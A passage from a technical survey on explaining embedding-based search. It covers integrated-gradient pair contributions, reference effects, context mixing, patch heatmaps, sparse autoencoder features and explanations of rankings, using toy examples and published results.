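The exact model scores higher than the off-the-shelf model only because of its extra training. The tuned model is the fair comparison because it had the same training. The exact model, which adds the shift, scores 0.3 points lower than the tuned model, a difference that is not statistically significant. The drop can be much larger for a model that hasn't already been trained to compare sentences. In the 2023 experiments, RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, scored 86.1 after ordinary training on the benchmark and 77.7 after training with the shift and the dot product.

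These tests cover sentence similarity, not search. To get exact contributions for a search system, an operator would have to retrain the encoder, recheck its ranking quality, and re-embed the whole collection.

### How the exact variant handles the cosine

Möller and colleagues argue that the cosine is safe to use because the numerical sum skips the reference and starts a small step along the path, where the embedding is no longer zero and can be scaled to length 1. This avoids a division by zero, but the contributions no longer add up to the cosine if the calculation differentiates through the scaling.

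In the toy model, as with integrated gradients, the path from zero to document 1 never changes the embedding's direction, so the steps add up to no net change. With 50 steps, cheap–budget and flights–airfare get +3.24 each and the other two pairs get −3.24 each. With 300 steps, the values grow to ±6.32. The total is 0 in both cases, although the cosine is 1.

A real encoder usually bends the path, so the total need not be zero. It approaches

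$$(\hat f(a) - u_a)\cdot(\hat g(b) - u_b),$$

where hats mark vectors of length 1 and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the directions in which the two embeddings leave zero. More steps don't bring this total closer to the cosine.

The code published with the method avoids the problem by leaving the scaling out of the derivatives. It computes contributions to the dot product of the unscaled embeddings, which add up correctly, and then divides each by $\|f(a)\|\,\|g(b)\|$, the product of the embedding lengths of the two actual texts, which stays fixed along the path. The resulting contributions add up to the cosine. For document 1, they match those of Hessian × Product with fixed lengths, and they also leave out any effect a word has on the length of its text's embedding.

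### Unmodified models and the "score plus one"

Most people want to explain a model they already use. The approximate variant skips the shift and the retraining and keeps padding sequences as references. If padding is unrelated to both texts, $s(r_a,b)$ and $s(a,r_b)$ are close to zero. But the two padding sequences are almost the same input, so the cosine between their embeddings is close to 1. The contributions therefore add up to

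$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \approx s(a,b) + 1 .$$

On the test sentences of the STS benchmark, Möller and colleagues found that 85.8% of the cosines between a sentence and its padding sequence were within 0.1 of zero. The cosine between the two padding sequences was below 0.9 in only 6.7% of cases. For any pair of texts, a user can encode the padding sequences, compute all three reference terms, and see how far the total departs from the score plus one.

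These figures come from one model, and others could behave quite differently. In a model where even unrelated texts have cosines around 0.7, two texts with a score of 0.85 might each have a cosine of 0.7 with padding. The total would then be 0.85 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 1 = 0.45, which is about half the score (0.85) and about a quarter of the score plus one (1.85). If the software divides by the lengths of the texts' embeddings, the approximation also requires the padding embeddings to be about as long as the texts' embeddings. If they were twice as long, the extra 1 would become 4.

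We can't tell from the size of the extra 1 which word pairs it was added to. If every padding token in the toy model is (0.5, −1), as in the earlier example of a reference perpendicular to the query, the padding embedding is (1, −2), which has a cosine of 0 with both the query and document 1. The table compares the contributions for this match under three treatments, all with fixed lengths.

| Pair | Zero reference | Padding reference, unmodified model | Padding reference, shifted model |
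|---|---|---|---|
| cheap–budget | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| cheap–airfare | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| flights–budget | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| flights–airfare | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The unmodified model's contributions add up to 2, which is the score plus 1. Most of the extra 1 goes to cheap–budget, which overtakes flights–airfare as the strongest pair. Cheap–airfare gets a positive contribution even though their vectors are perpendicular, because both words differ from the padding token in partly the same way.

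After the shift, the total is the shifted model's cosine, which is also 1 here, but every contribution is exactly half of what it was, so the ranking of the pairs doesn't change. Möller and colleagues call exact contributions "provably correct" because they add up to the score. The proof covers the total, but its division among pairs still depends on the reference, as it does with integrated gradients.

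### How far the two variants agree

To test the approximation, Möller and colleagues compared the contributions in their tuned model with those in their exact model on all 1,379 test pairs. They used the token vectors at layers 7 to 11 of the 12-layer network instead of the input token vectors. The method can start from the token vectors at any layer and treat the remaining layers as the encoder.

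The two sets of contributions agreed most in layers near the output and for similar sentences. At layer 11, their rank correlation averaged 0.81 for sentence pairs with scores above 0.75. For pairs with scores above 0.5, it averaged 0.60 at layer 10 and 0.40 at layer 9.

Agreement was higher for the strongest pairs than for the full rankings, which include many tiny contributions. For scores above 0.5, Möller and colleagues took the ten largest contributions from each model and divided the number of pairs on both lists by the number on either list. The result was 0.83 at layer 11 and 0.60 at layer 8. For the top three, it was 0.88 and 0.75. They conclude that approximate contributions are trustworthy in very late layers but should be treated with caution in earlier ones.

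The correlations, however, partly measure how much two separately trained models resemble each other. The tuned and exact models had different weights because one trained without the shift and the other with it. With fixed lengths and the same weights, the two variants rank all pairs identically, as in the toy model. The difference in weights may also explain why agreement falls in earlier layers, since the contributions at layer 11 depend on one remaining layer of weights and those at layer 9 on three. High agreement still suggests that a finding doesn't depend on the details of training, but the test can't isolate the distortion from the extra 1.

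Agreement was worst for dissimilar sentences, probably because of the reference term. Let $c$ be the padding embedding, scaled to length 1. In an unmodified model, the movement from padding to any text includes a step away from $c$. Even unrelated texts share this step, which adds about 1 to the total. For a pair with a score of 0.1, the contributions add up to about 1.1, and only a small part of that concerns the match, compared with nearly half for a pair with a score of 0.9. The exact model has learned to give unrelated texts scores near zero after the shift, so it can't have the same large shared component. The contributions in a dissimilar pair may also be small or cancel, which makes their ranking sensitive to noise.

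In search, this makes the approximate variant better suited to explaining a strong match than a document's low score.

### Images and captions

The derivation does not require the two encoders to be the same. Moeller and colleagues used this to extend the method to CLIP, with a black image as the reference for the image and a fixed-length sequence of padding tokens as the reference for the caption. This gives one number for each pair of image patch and caption token. To make a heatmap for a phrase, they add up the numbers for its tokens at each patch. Adding up the numbers for each token over the patches in an image region shows which words the region matches.

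For this setting, they assume that all three reference terms are near zero, including the score between the two references. A black image and a row of padding tokens come from different encoders, so there is no reason to expect their embeddings to match as those of two padding sequences do. The contributions should then add up to about the score, without the extra 1.

The assumption is worth checking because small reference terms matter more when scores are low. If a matching image and caption had a cosine of 0.3 and each reference term were 0.15, the contributions would add up to 0.15, half the score. Moeller and colleagues also apply the method to two images or two captions, using the same encoder on both sides. The two references are then the same or nearly the same input, so the sum again includes the extra 1.

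With zero references and a single step, taken at the actual input, the integrated Jacobians become ordinary Jacobians. The formula is then Hessian × Product applied to token and patch vectors inside the network, which is equivalent to Interaction-CAM, an earlier extension of Grad-CAM to pairs. Moeller and colleagues used 50 steps and the second-last layer of each encoder, and located captioned objects more accurately than with the single-step version.

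### Steps, layers and computing cost

The numerical sum approaches the integral as the number of steps grows, at a rate that depends on the model and the layer. In 2023, Möller and colleagues measured the difference between the total contribution and the score for two 12-layer models adapted to give exact contributions.

| Starting model | Layer explained | Steps | Average error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
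| Sentence encoder (MPNet) | 9 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Sentence encoder (MPNet) | 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Sentence encoder (MPNet) | below 7 | 2,500 | not yet converging |
| Language model (RoBERTa) | input | 2,500 | 0.01 |

The last two rows show that depth alone doesn't determine the error, since both models have 12 layers. In a shallower sentence encoder, the errors converged with few steps at every layer. For the MPNet model, the contributions of the input tokens themselves were impractical to compute, so the explanations cover token vectors from later layers, which already contain information from the surrounding words.

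A small error in the total doesn't guarantee accurate contributions from individual token pairs, because their errors can cancel. The method divides the change from $f(r_a)$ to $f(a)$ into one vector per token, so a stricter check is whether these vectors add up to that change in every embedding coordinate. A 768-dimensional embedding gives 768 checks per text instead of one for the pair of texts.

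Most of the computation goes into the Jacobians. One backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian at one point on the path. With 768 rows and 50 steps, each text needs 38,400 backward passes, so a pair needs 76,800, compared with 1,536 for Hessian × Product. With 2,500 steps, a pair needs 3.84 million. Software can process many steps in one batch, which saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. Explaining a late layer takes less computation because each backward pass stops at that layer. For layer 9, it runs through only the last three layers.

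The table of coordinate pairs can also exceed available memory. If each token vector has 768 numbers, two ten-token texts have 59 million pairs, which take up about 240 megabytes at four bytes per number. Two 512-token passages have 155 billion pairs, which take up about 620 gigabytes. Storing only one vector per token, as Hessian × Product does, reduces this to about 390,000 numbers per passage.

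Forward-mode differentiation needs one pass per token at each integration step, or 500 passes for a ten-token text with 50 steps. This is far fewer than the 38,400 backward passes, but most of the reduction disappears for a passage of several hundred tokens.

### Tools for newer embedding models

Two software packages apply the approximate variant to newer models. Retrivex (2025) lists about twenty models on which its developer tested the method, including the multilingual models BGE-M3 and multilingual-e5-large, the code-search model bge-code-v1, and a 300-million-parameter medical version of EmbeddingGemma. The list shows that the calculation runs on these models but includes no error figures.

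By default, Retrivex uses 250 steps and the encoder layer with index 0, the earliest it can select. In the MPNet experiments, early layers had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps, so these defaults could give unreliable contributions in a similar model. The package can return the individual reference similarities, which a user can combine with the score to check the total. It can also move the computation from the GPU to the CPU to save memory.

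In *Similar, but why?*, Opitz, Michail and colleagues (2026) present XPLAINSIM, a toolkit that extends the original code to multilingual and retrieval models. They found that the raw tables are often flat, with no clear links between words, and offer two ways to simplify them. MaxAlign keeps a link only if each of the two tokens is the other's strongest partner. FlowAlign uses optimal transport to match all tokens of one text to those of the other, favouring pairs with high contributions. In their example, the simplified table links "dog" in an English sentence to "Hund" in a German one. Both methods replace the contributions with yes-or-no links, so the result no longer divides the score among token pairs.

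The XPLAINSIM documentation describes the table's total as an approximation of the similarity. For an unmodified model with padding references, however, the derivation gives a total of about 1 plus the similarity, so a user who compares the total with the score may see a large gap even when the integration is accurate.

Even with the toolkit, the main obstacle to using the method in search is the amount of computation it requires. Opitz and colleagues write that this makes the method infeasible for long texts without further adaptations.

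## What a highlighted word or image patch stands for

To save computation, many published maps start from token vectors deep inside the network instead of the input. Their rows and columns are still labeled with the original words, which assumes that the vector at the position of "airfare" still represents "airfare" ten layers later. Attention makes this assumption doubtful, because in every layer it adds information from other positions to each token's vector.

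### How much of a word stays at its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, which has 12 layers. For each token vector at each layer, they computed the derivatives with respect to every input token. They calculated the share from the token's own input by dividing the norm of its derivative by the sum of the norms for all inputs. Over 408 texts averaging 58 tokens, the median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

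An equal split among 58 tokens would give each 1.7%, so a position still depends on its own word much more than on a typical other word. But in the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the position's own word at 30% of positions. These shares are based on gradient norms, so they measure sensitivity, which may differ from contribution.

Even so, the original word can usually be recovered from its last-layer vector. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer vectors back to input vectors, then looked for the nearest input token in the same text. They found the right token 93% of the time. Identifying a word takes only a little information about it, so most of the vector's content could still come from elsewhere.

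Most of the information added to a token comes from nearby tokens. The closest neighbours had the largest influence at every layer, although distant tokens gained influence in later layers. A word highlighted at a late layer may therefore be better read as standing for the phrase around it.

Attention weights are a poor substitute for these measurements of mixing. Brunner and colleagues prove that when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) adds that other parts of a layer also affect how information mixes. Its alternative, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other tokens' vectors change.

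### What mixing does to a map

Suppose the toy encoder mixes the two word vectors of document 1, "budget airfare", before adding them up. Each position's new vector is a quarter of its own vector plus three quarters of the other's. The "budget" vector becomes (1.5, 0.25) and the "airfare" vector becomes (0.5, 0.75). They still add up to (2, 1), so the dot product with the query is still 5.

| Position | Contribution before mixing | Contribution after mixing |
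|---|---|---|
| budget | 1 | 3.25 |
| airfare | 4 | 1.75 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

Both columns add up to the score, so both pass a completeness check. The second column correctly divides the score among the mixed vectors, but it is a mistake to read 3.25 as the contribution of the word "budget", because 3 of those points came from "airfare".

Starting from a late layer saves computation, and it also shows which intermediate vectors the remaining layers use. Möller and colleagues argue that this is interesting in its own right because intermediate vectors in a transformer still correspond to input tokens or their contexts. Moeller and colleagues, who explain the second-last layer of CLIP's encoders, acknowledge that these vectors are not strictly tied to the input at their position.

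### Signs that change with depth

The choice of layer can reverse the apparent effect of a word. Möller and colleagues computed pair contributions for 1,000 sentence pairs in their adapted MPNet sentence encoder. At layer 11 of 12, 38% of the contributions were negative, while at the output about 95% were positive. In one example, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence. It counts against the match at an intermediate layer, but the output map does not show this effect.

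Mixing can produce such a change. If both positions in document 2 held the average of "flights" and "delayed", which is (1, −0.5), each would contribute 1.5 to the score of 3. The map would no longer show the −1 from "delayed", although the word would still lower the score.

Pooling makes the connection clearer. If an encoder averages its $n$ output vectors $h_i$, and the other text has $m$ output vectors $h'_j$, the dot product of the two embeddings is

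$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i h_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac1m\sum_j h'_j\Big) = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} h_i\cdot h'_j .$$

With a zero reference, the output map is a table of dot products between token vectors, and computing it requires no gradients. When all the vectors in a text encode much the same context, they point in similar directions, and most of the dot products have the same sign as the score. This may explain why Möller and colleagues describe output contributions as "not very expressive", though they did not test it.

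The percentages count every pair equally, however small its contribution, so they don't show how much the negative pairs lower the score. The negative value for "poorly" is also measured at layer 11, after eleven rounds of mixing, when that word's position contains information from other words too. Deleting "poorly" and encoding the sentence again would show whether the word itself lowers the score.

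### Token matching without gradients

Some retrievers keep one vector per token and compare the vectors only after encoding, which is known as late interaction. ColBERT, a text retriever from 2020, finds the best match in the document for each query token and adds up these maxima:

$$s(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j\, q_i\cdot d_j .$$

The score is a sum over pairs of tokens, so a program can display each pair's contribution directly. In their 2025 primer, Opitz and colleagues recommend models that score this way for quickly seeing which parts of a query and a document matched.

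For the toy vectors, this rule still gives document 1 a score of 1 + 4 = 5. Document 2 gets 4 instead of 3, because the rule matches "cheap" with "flights" (dot product 0) rather than "delayed" (dot product −1). The full table of dot products still contains the −1, but the score does not use it, so a display should mark the maxima, as Opitz and colleagues do in their example.

Even the marked pairs can mislead a reader about the input. With the mixed vectors for document 1, "cheap" best matches the "airfare" position, at 0.75, and "flights" best matches the "budget" position, at 3. These are the actual terms of the score, which is now 3.75, but they pair the words the wrong way round. Opitz and colleagues warn more generally that aligning token embeddings is not the same as aligning input tokens.

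### Heatmaps on page images

ColPali applies late interaction to images of document pages. It divides a page into a 32 × 32 grid of patches, and its heatmaps colour each patch by its cosine similarity to one query token. *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) lists newer models that also keep one vector per patch, including ColQwen3-4B and ColModernVBERT, so they support the same kind of heatmap.

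Zimmermann and Boussard (2025) argue in *Needle in a Patched Haystack* that these heatmaps are fragile and often misleading. They object that each patch vector depends on the whole page, that a cosine has no direct link to the model's decision, and that similarity is not the same as attention.

ColPali's score is the sum of each query token's best match, according to the late-interaction formula that Zimmermann and Boussard themselves give. If the vectors have length 1, the cosine of the brightest patch for each query token is exactly one term of that sum. The claim that a cosine has no link to the decision is therefore too strong for ColPali.

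The objection does hold for the rest of the map. Suppose two patches have cosines of 0.80 and 0.79 with a query word. They look equally bright, but only the 0.80 enters the score. Deleting that patch's vector would lower the score by just 0.01, because the 0.79 would then be used instead. So a bright patch may contribute nothing to the score, and removing a patch that supplies a large term may barely change it.

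The difference between similarity and attention is not an objection to a map of similarities. Zimmermann and Boussard also recommend attention distributions as a more faithful alternative, even though they cite evidence that attention often fails to reflect importance.

Their point about page-wide context is much more serious, because it concerns what the patch vectors contain. We cannot tell from a cosine of 0.80 between "hour" and a patch whether the information came from the pixels in that patch or from a heading elsewhere on the page. Gradient methods can address this because, once we know the best match for each query token, the score is a sum of ordinary dot products, and the methods for pair contributions can trace each dot product back to the pixels.

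Zimmermann and Boussard also tested the maps on synthetic pages with one special patch. In the simplest set, the special patch was black and the rest of the page was white. In the others, it contained a word, and the rest of the page was blank, filled with other words, or filled with placeholder text. They mainly checked whether the brightest patch on the map was the special one.

On the white pages, ColPali's brightest patch was never the black one, although the black patch often ranked near the top. A ring of patches near the bottom left also behaved differently from the rest, and the researchers traced this to ColPali's image encoder. ColQwen, a related model, also had a bias centred on the bottom left. Accuracy improved as the pages became more like real documents. Distracting words with related meanings made both models slightly worse at finding the right patch.

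These tests measure where the best match falls. They give good reason not to treat the brightest patch as the source of the model's evidence, but they do not show that the map misrepresents the score. If the brightest patch for a word is blank, ColPali's score does take that word's term from a blank patch. The third model tested, Gemma-3, was not trained for retrieval, so there was no retrieval score for its cosines to explain.

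Some terms of a score may also have no location on the page. *NeoMME* (2026), a paper on a model for text and images, shows a map for the word "hour" in a question about electricity generation, with the chart title, axis label and numbered hours bright. But the model can also match query tokens to structural positions that correspond to no part of the image, and the map omits these. Some bright background patches may also hold information about the image as a whole, as is known to happen in vision transformers. *NeoMME* treats the map as "a qualitative diagnostic, not a complete explanation of the retrieval score".

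When a model represents each image with one vector, its score may not include similarities between patches and tokens. CLIP's score, for example, uses the class token's output vector but not the patches' output vectors. Moeller and colleagues nevertheless compared maps made by multiplying patch and token vectors with integrated Jacobians, using the original CLIP model and COCO photographs.

| Map | Brightest patch inside the named object's box | Area under the score curve as patches are deleted (lower is better) |
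|---|---|---|
| Products of output vectors | 21.4% | 23.97 |
| Products of second-last-layer vectors | 38.1% | 20.91 |
| Integrated Jacobians, second-last layer | 79.0% | 16.33 |
| Random order | not reported | 20.47 |

Deleting patches in the order given by the output vectors lowered the score less than deleting them at random. The kind of product that gives the exact terms of ColPali's score therefore explains CLIP's score poorly. The 79% for integrated Jacobians also suggests that, despite the mixing, CLIP's late patch vectors still carry much of the information from their own part of the image.

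### From the table to the picture

Software usually has to combine or simplify the contributions before displaying them as a map. Tokenizers often split words into pieces, so someone has to choose how to merge the pieces' contributions into one value per word. Suppose a tokenizer splits "airfare" into "air" and "fare", with contributions of 3 and 1. Adding them gives 4 and preserves document 1's total of 5. Averaging them, as Möller and colleagues do when they compare parts of speech, gives 2 and reduces the displayed total to 3. Averaging keeps words with many pieces from dominating such a comparison, but the displayed contributions no longer add up to the score.

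Image maps also need enlarging. Zimmermann and Boussard describe how ColPali's software interpolates between patches to produce a smooth overlay. This makes the map look more detailed than its grid of 1,024 values.

The largest changes come from methods that turn a table of contributions into a few links. FlowAlign, one of the two methods in the XPLAINSIM toolkit, gives every token a weight of 1 and converts higher contributions into lower costs. It then finds the way to move all the weight from one text to the other at the lowest total cost, and keeps every link that carries a weight of more than 0.029.

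Opitz and colleagues compared the resulting links with human word alignments between English and ten other languages. They scored the links by F1, which combines the share of links that are correct (precision) with the share of human links found (recall). The other method, MaxAlign, keeps only mutual best matches.

| Model | F1 with MaxAlign | F1 with FlowAlign |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, a general-purpose language model | 0.11 | 0.49 |
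| Multilingual MiniLM | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Multilingual E5 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Multilingual GTE | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Linking words in order, without any model, gave 0.25. For XLM-R, recall rose from 0.06 to 0.47 while precision stayed at about 0.52. The contributions were the same in both cases, so the entire improvement came from how the software selected links. Opitz and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.029 because it worked best on separate human alignments. High agreement with human alignments therefore shows that the contributions contain useful information about translation, but not that each link helped the match.

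In Document 2, the pair contributions are 4 for flights–flights, −1 for cheap–delayed and 0 for the other two pairs. MaxAlign draws only flights–flights, but FlowAlign must also move the weight of "cheap" to some word. If its plan maximizes the total contribution, it links flights–flights and cheap–delayed, since 4 − 1 is more than 0 + 0. The picture then shows "cheap" and "delayed" as matching, although they are the only pair that lowers the similarity score.

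### Features instead of words

Sparse autoencoders explain an embedding in terms of themes rather than positions in the input. They rewrite the embedding as a small set of active features, which a language model then labels. Park and colleagues used SimLM, a dense retriever, and trained theirs on its embeddings of about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries. They used 32 times as many features as the embedding has coordinates and varied how many could be active at once.

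A language model was used to test whether a feature has a clear meaning. It received nine passages that strongly activate the feature and one random passage that does not, and had to pick out the random one. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Active features | Reconstruction error | Ranking quality (original: 0.411) | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 86% |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 81% |
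| 128 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 76% |

More active features reproduce the embedding better but are harder to interpret. For their descriptions, Park and colleagues used 32 active features, the setting with the clearest explanations and the least accurate reconstruction.

They also built a search system that uses the features directly, with a formula modelled on BM25 that replaces words with features. This system reached a ranking quality of 0.368, compared with 0.183 for BM25. Its feature terms explain its own scores exactly, but do not exactly explain SimLM's.

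A document's relevance may depend on something the text leaves implicit, which a sparse autoencoder may not recover as a clear feature. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to make such content easier to find. For each training document, a language model writes a summary, a description of the document's purpose, and a set of questions and answers. Small networks then learn to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's own embedding. The explanation of a match consists of the features active in both the query and at least one of the document's embeddings, original or predicted.

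In their example, the query asks about Karl Marx's account of profit, and the passage discusses surplus value. A standard sparse autoencoder finds shared features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval finds the far more informative "Surplus value and capitalist profit". However, that feature is inactive in the sparse code of the document's original embedding, which is the only document embedding the retriever uses to compute its score.

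Cai and colleagues tested whether the selected features matter to the original score. They removed the features' directions from the document's original embedding and recomputed the cosine. Similarity fell on all seven datasets, and on average it fell more than when they removed the same number of features found by the standard method. Keeping only the selected directions raised similarity. For features active in the document but not shared with the query, removing them raised similarity and keeping only them lowered it.

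Part of this result follows from how the features were selected. A feature active in the query usually points in a similar direction to the query's embedding, so removing it from the document tends to lower the cosine similarity. The comparison with the standard method is more informative, but it may favour Xetrieval, because Cai and colleagues matched the number of features by keeping those with the highest joint activation from Xetrieval's set.

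Given only a feature's label, a language model predicted more accurately which texts activate it when the feature came from Xetrieval than when it came from the standard method or an untrained autoencoder. To test whether features matter across a whole task, Cai and colleagues used 30% of the queries in each task to identify features associated with relevant documents, then weakened those features for the remaining queries. This lowered ranking quality on most datasets. The exception was a collection of short tweets on many topics, which may have few important features in common. The whole-task test ranked documents by reconstructed embeddings, so it is weaker evidence about the original retriever than the test on individual matches.

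Gradients can link a feature back to the words that activated it. In a typical sparse autoencoder, an active feature's strength is a weighted sum of embedding coordinates plus a constant. If the weights are $w$, the gradient with respect to the token vectors is $J^\top w$, the same expression as for a dot product with $w$ in place of the query. For a toy feature that measures only the "good deal" coordinate, "budget" contributes 1 in document 1 and "airfare" contributes 0. The backward pass has to continue to the input vectors for the result to refer to words, because each position at a late layer includes information from its neighbours.

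## Explaining a ranking instead of a score

A search engine orders its results by score, so only the differences between scores affect the ranking. A query word can therefore contribute most of every document's score without affecting the ranking. In the toy model, the query word "flights" contributes 4 to the scores of both document 1, "budget airfare", and document 2, "flights delayed". The word "cheap" contributes 1 to the first score and −1 to the second, so it accounts for the whole gap of 2.

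In *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System*, ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues (2018) give an example where the range of a feature matters too. Their score is $0.2x_0 + 0.3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ run from 0 to 1 but $x_2$ only from 0.6 to 1. The top item has the value 1 for all three features, so $x_2$ contributes most to its score. Lowering $x_2$ to its minimum of 0.6 reduces the score from 1 to 0.8, and the item stays first. Lowering $x_1$ to 0 instead reduces the score to 0.7, and the item falls to second place.

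### Differentiating the gap

Two documents in the same result list share a query, so we can subtract their scores and differentiate the result with respect to the query's words. Let $x$ be the query's token vectors, $f$ the encoder, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the two document embeddings. Under the dot product, the gap and its gradient are

$$\Delta(x) = f(x)\cdot(d_1 - d_2), \qquad \nabla_x \Delta = J^\top (d_1 - d_2).$$

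In the toy model, the gradient $d_1 - d_2$ is (0, 2), so the air travel component cancels. Multiplying each query word's vector by this gradient gives 2 for "cheap" and 0 for "flights". Under the cosine, the gap between the two documents' scores is the contrastive score of Lin and colleagues, with the query as the item, document 1 as the corpus and document 2 as the foil. Integrated gradients is linear in the score, so a user can also compute the contributions for each document separately and subtract them word by word.

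The words in one document have no counterparts in the other, so they cannot be subtracted this way. Pair contributions show that "airfare" in document 1 and "flights" in document 2 cancel, because both get their 4 points from the query word "flights".

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) avoids the problem by constructing the documents it compares. One document contains a sentence that names both the subject of a question and the answer. The other replaces that sentence with one that names only the subject. The difference between their scores measures the effect of the replacement.

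Comparing scores also helps with perfect matches, whose cosine gradient is zero. Document 1 is a perfect match but document 2 is not, so the gradient of the cosine gap is (−0.16, 0.32) for each query word. Gradient × input gives 0.32 to "cheap" and −0.32 to "flights". These attributions are no longer all zero, but they add up to 0 instead of the gap of 0.4.

Treating the query's length as a constant recovers the missing 0.4, giving 0.4 to "cheap" and 0 to "flights". For a single score, this shortcut leaves out part of how the cosine responds to the input. It loses no information about the order of a ranking, because dividing every score by the same query length cannot change that order. *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026) proves this for queries modified by a correction vector, where scaling the result to length 1 preserves the order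 of all documents and any ties.

### Choosing a competitor

Suppose a third document, "budget hotels", has the vectors (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). Its score is 2, so document 1 leads it by 3. "Cheap" contributes 1 to both documents, while "flights" contributes 4 to document 1 and 1 to document 3. Document 1 therefore outranks document 2 because of "cheap" and document 3 because of "flights", so an explanation of document 1's rank is incomplete unless it names the document being compared.

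For a visible result, the neighbour directly above or below is a natural choice. For a missing document, it is the last result shown.

In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about recommender systems: "Why is item A ranked higher than item B?" They search a user's profile for the past items that account for the order of two recommendations, so the profile takes the place of the query.

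The best evidence that comparing against a competitor makes gradient explanations more informative comes from language models. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) examines why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient × input on the score of "barking" alone usually highlights the word just before the predicted one. That word helps explain why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but not which verb. Subtracting the score of "crying" before taking the gradient highlights "dog", and subtracting the score of "walking" highlights "stop".

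They then used sentences in which grammar determines the relevant word. For example, "teenagers" calls for "themselves" rather than "herself". Overall, the contrastive explanations matched these words better than the ordinary ones, which did not always outperform random scores. The contrastive explanations also helped people predict which of two words the model had chosen. The grammar test assumes that the model relies on the word a linguist would point to, so it measures plausibility as much as faithfulness. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on embedding search, although the calculation would be the same, with one input and two competing scores.

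An item's rank is one more than the number of items that score higher, so comparing the item with every other item determines its rank. A single comparison is too little. Ter Hoeve and colleagues go further, arguing that comparing pairs is not enough and that only the whole list can explain a rank.

### Keeping the reference the same

If $r$ is the reference input for the query, completeness takes the form

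$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(\Delta) = \Delta(x) - \Delta(r).$$

The contributions add up to the gap only if the reference has the same score with both documents. This condition is easier to meet than that of the exact version of integrated Jacobians, which requires a reference that scores zero with every text. The table shows what happens to the gap of 2 between documents 1 and 2 under the dot product.

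| Each reference token, for document 1 | Each reference token, for document 2 | cheap | flights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, −1) | (0.5, −1) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The reference in the third row scores 0 with document 1 but 4 with document 2, and that difference affects the contributions. In the last row, each reference scores the two documents equally, but using a different reference for each document makes "flights" count against document 1. Subtracting pair contributions carries this risk in practice, because software that uses a padding sequence as long as each document gives documents of different lengths different references.

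### Adding up contributions over the top results

A common shortcut is to explain several results separately and combine the explanations. Yüksel and Kamps used this approach to study domain adaptation, which retrains a retriever for a new subject area. They started from a DistilBERT dual encoder trained on web search questions. The adapted versions had been trained further on queries that a language model wrote for documents from the new area, with a cross-encoder estimating each document's relevance.

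Adaptation improved search considerably, raising nDCG@10 from 0.651 to 0.716 on TREC-COVID (biomedical papers) and from 0.267 to 0.368 on FiQA (financial questions). nDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear among the first ten results, especially near the top.

To find out what had changed, Yüksel and Kamps computed integrated gradients for the dot product, with padding references for the query and the document in turn. They added up each token's contributions over the 25 highest-ranked documents and drew the totals as word clouds. For a financial query about gold, "hedge" and "gold" stood out after adaptation, while "is" and "french" had stood out before it. For a COVID-19 query, "corona" stood out both before and after adaptation, and "treatment" gained weight.

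Yüksel and Kamps also added up the contributions of title words in one randomly chosen relevant paper for each TREC-COVID query. The total was positive for the adapted model and clearly negative for the original. They acknowledge that the adapted model may have learned to rely on either titles or opening words, because the adaptation data placed each title at the start of its document.

Yüksel and Kamps call the word clouds a ranking-based explanation, but the totals measure what raises the top scores in general. Over documents 1 and 2 of the toy model, "airfare" and "flights" would be the largest words, at 4 each, but they don't affect the order. For the same reason, a word such as "corona", which most papers in a COVID-19 collection are likely to share, can dominate the cloud. Explaining why these 25 documents outrank the rest would require comparing them with lower-ranked documents, which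 Yüksel and Kamps leave to future work.

The comparison between models is also weakened because each model supplied its own top 25 documents. A word can appear larger in one model's cloud because that model weights it more or because more of its retrieved documents contain the word. Using the same documents for both models would separate the two effects. The word clouds also cover only a small sample of queries.

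Yüksel and Kamps explained trained models on actual queries, so Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026) are wrong to object in *IMRNNs* that this kind of analysis identifies tokens with high gradients during training. They also object that it does not show which concepts matter during a search. Their own method adds small networks that adjust the query and document embeddings, trained to widen the margin between a relevant and an irrelevant document. It then finds the vocabulary words whose vectors point in the direction of each adjustment. Those words describe how the added networks changed the embeddings, so they cannot explain the original ranking, and they may not appear in the document.

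### Rewriting queries with averaged contributions

Garouani and Mothe use combined contributions to rewrite queries. They give a language model, Mistral 7B, the query and each token's average contribution over the top five documents. They prompt it to preserve tokens with high scores, clarify those with low or negative scores, and avoid new concepts. They then run the rewritten query through the same retriever.

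They compared this with the original query, a rewrite from the same prompt without the scores, and a shortened query that kept only tokens scoring above the query's average. The table gives nDCG@10 for SPLADE, a retriever whose embeddings have one coordinate for each vocabulary entry.

| Collection | Original query | High-scoring tokens only | Rewritten without scores | Rewritten with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
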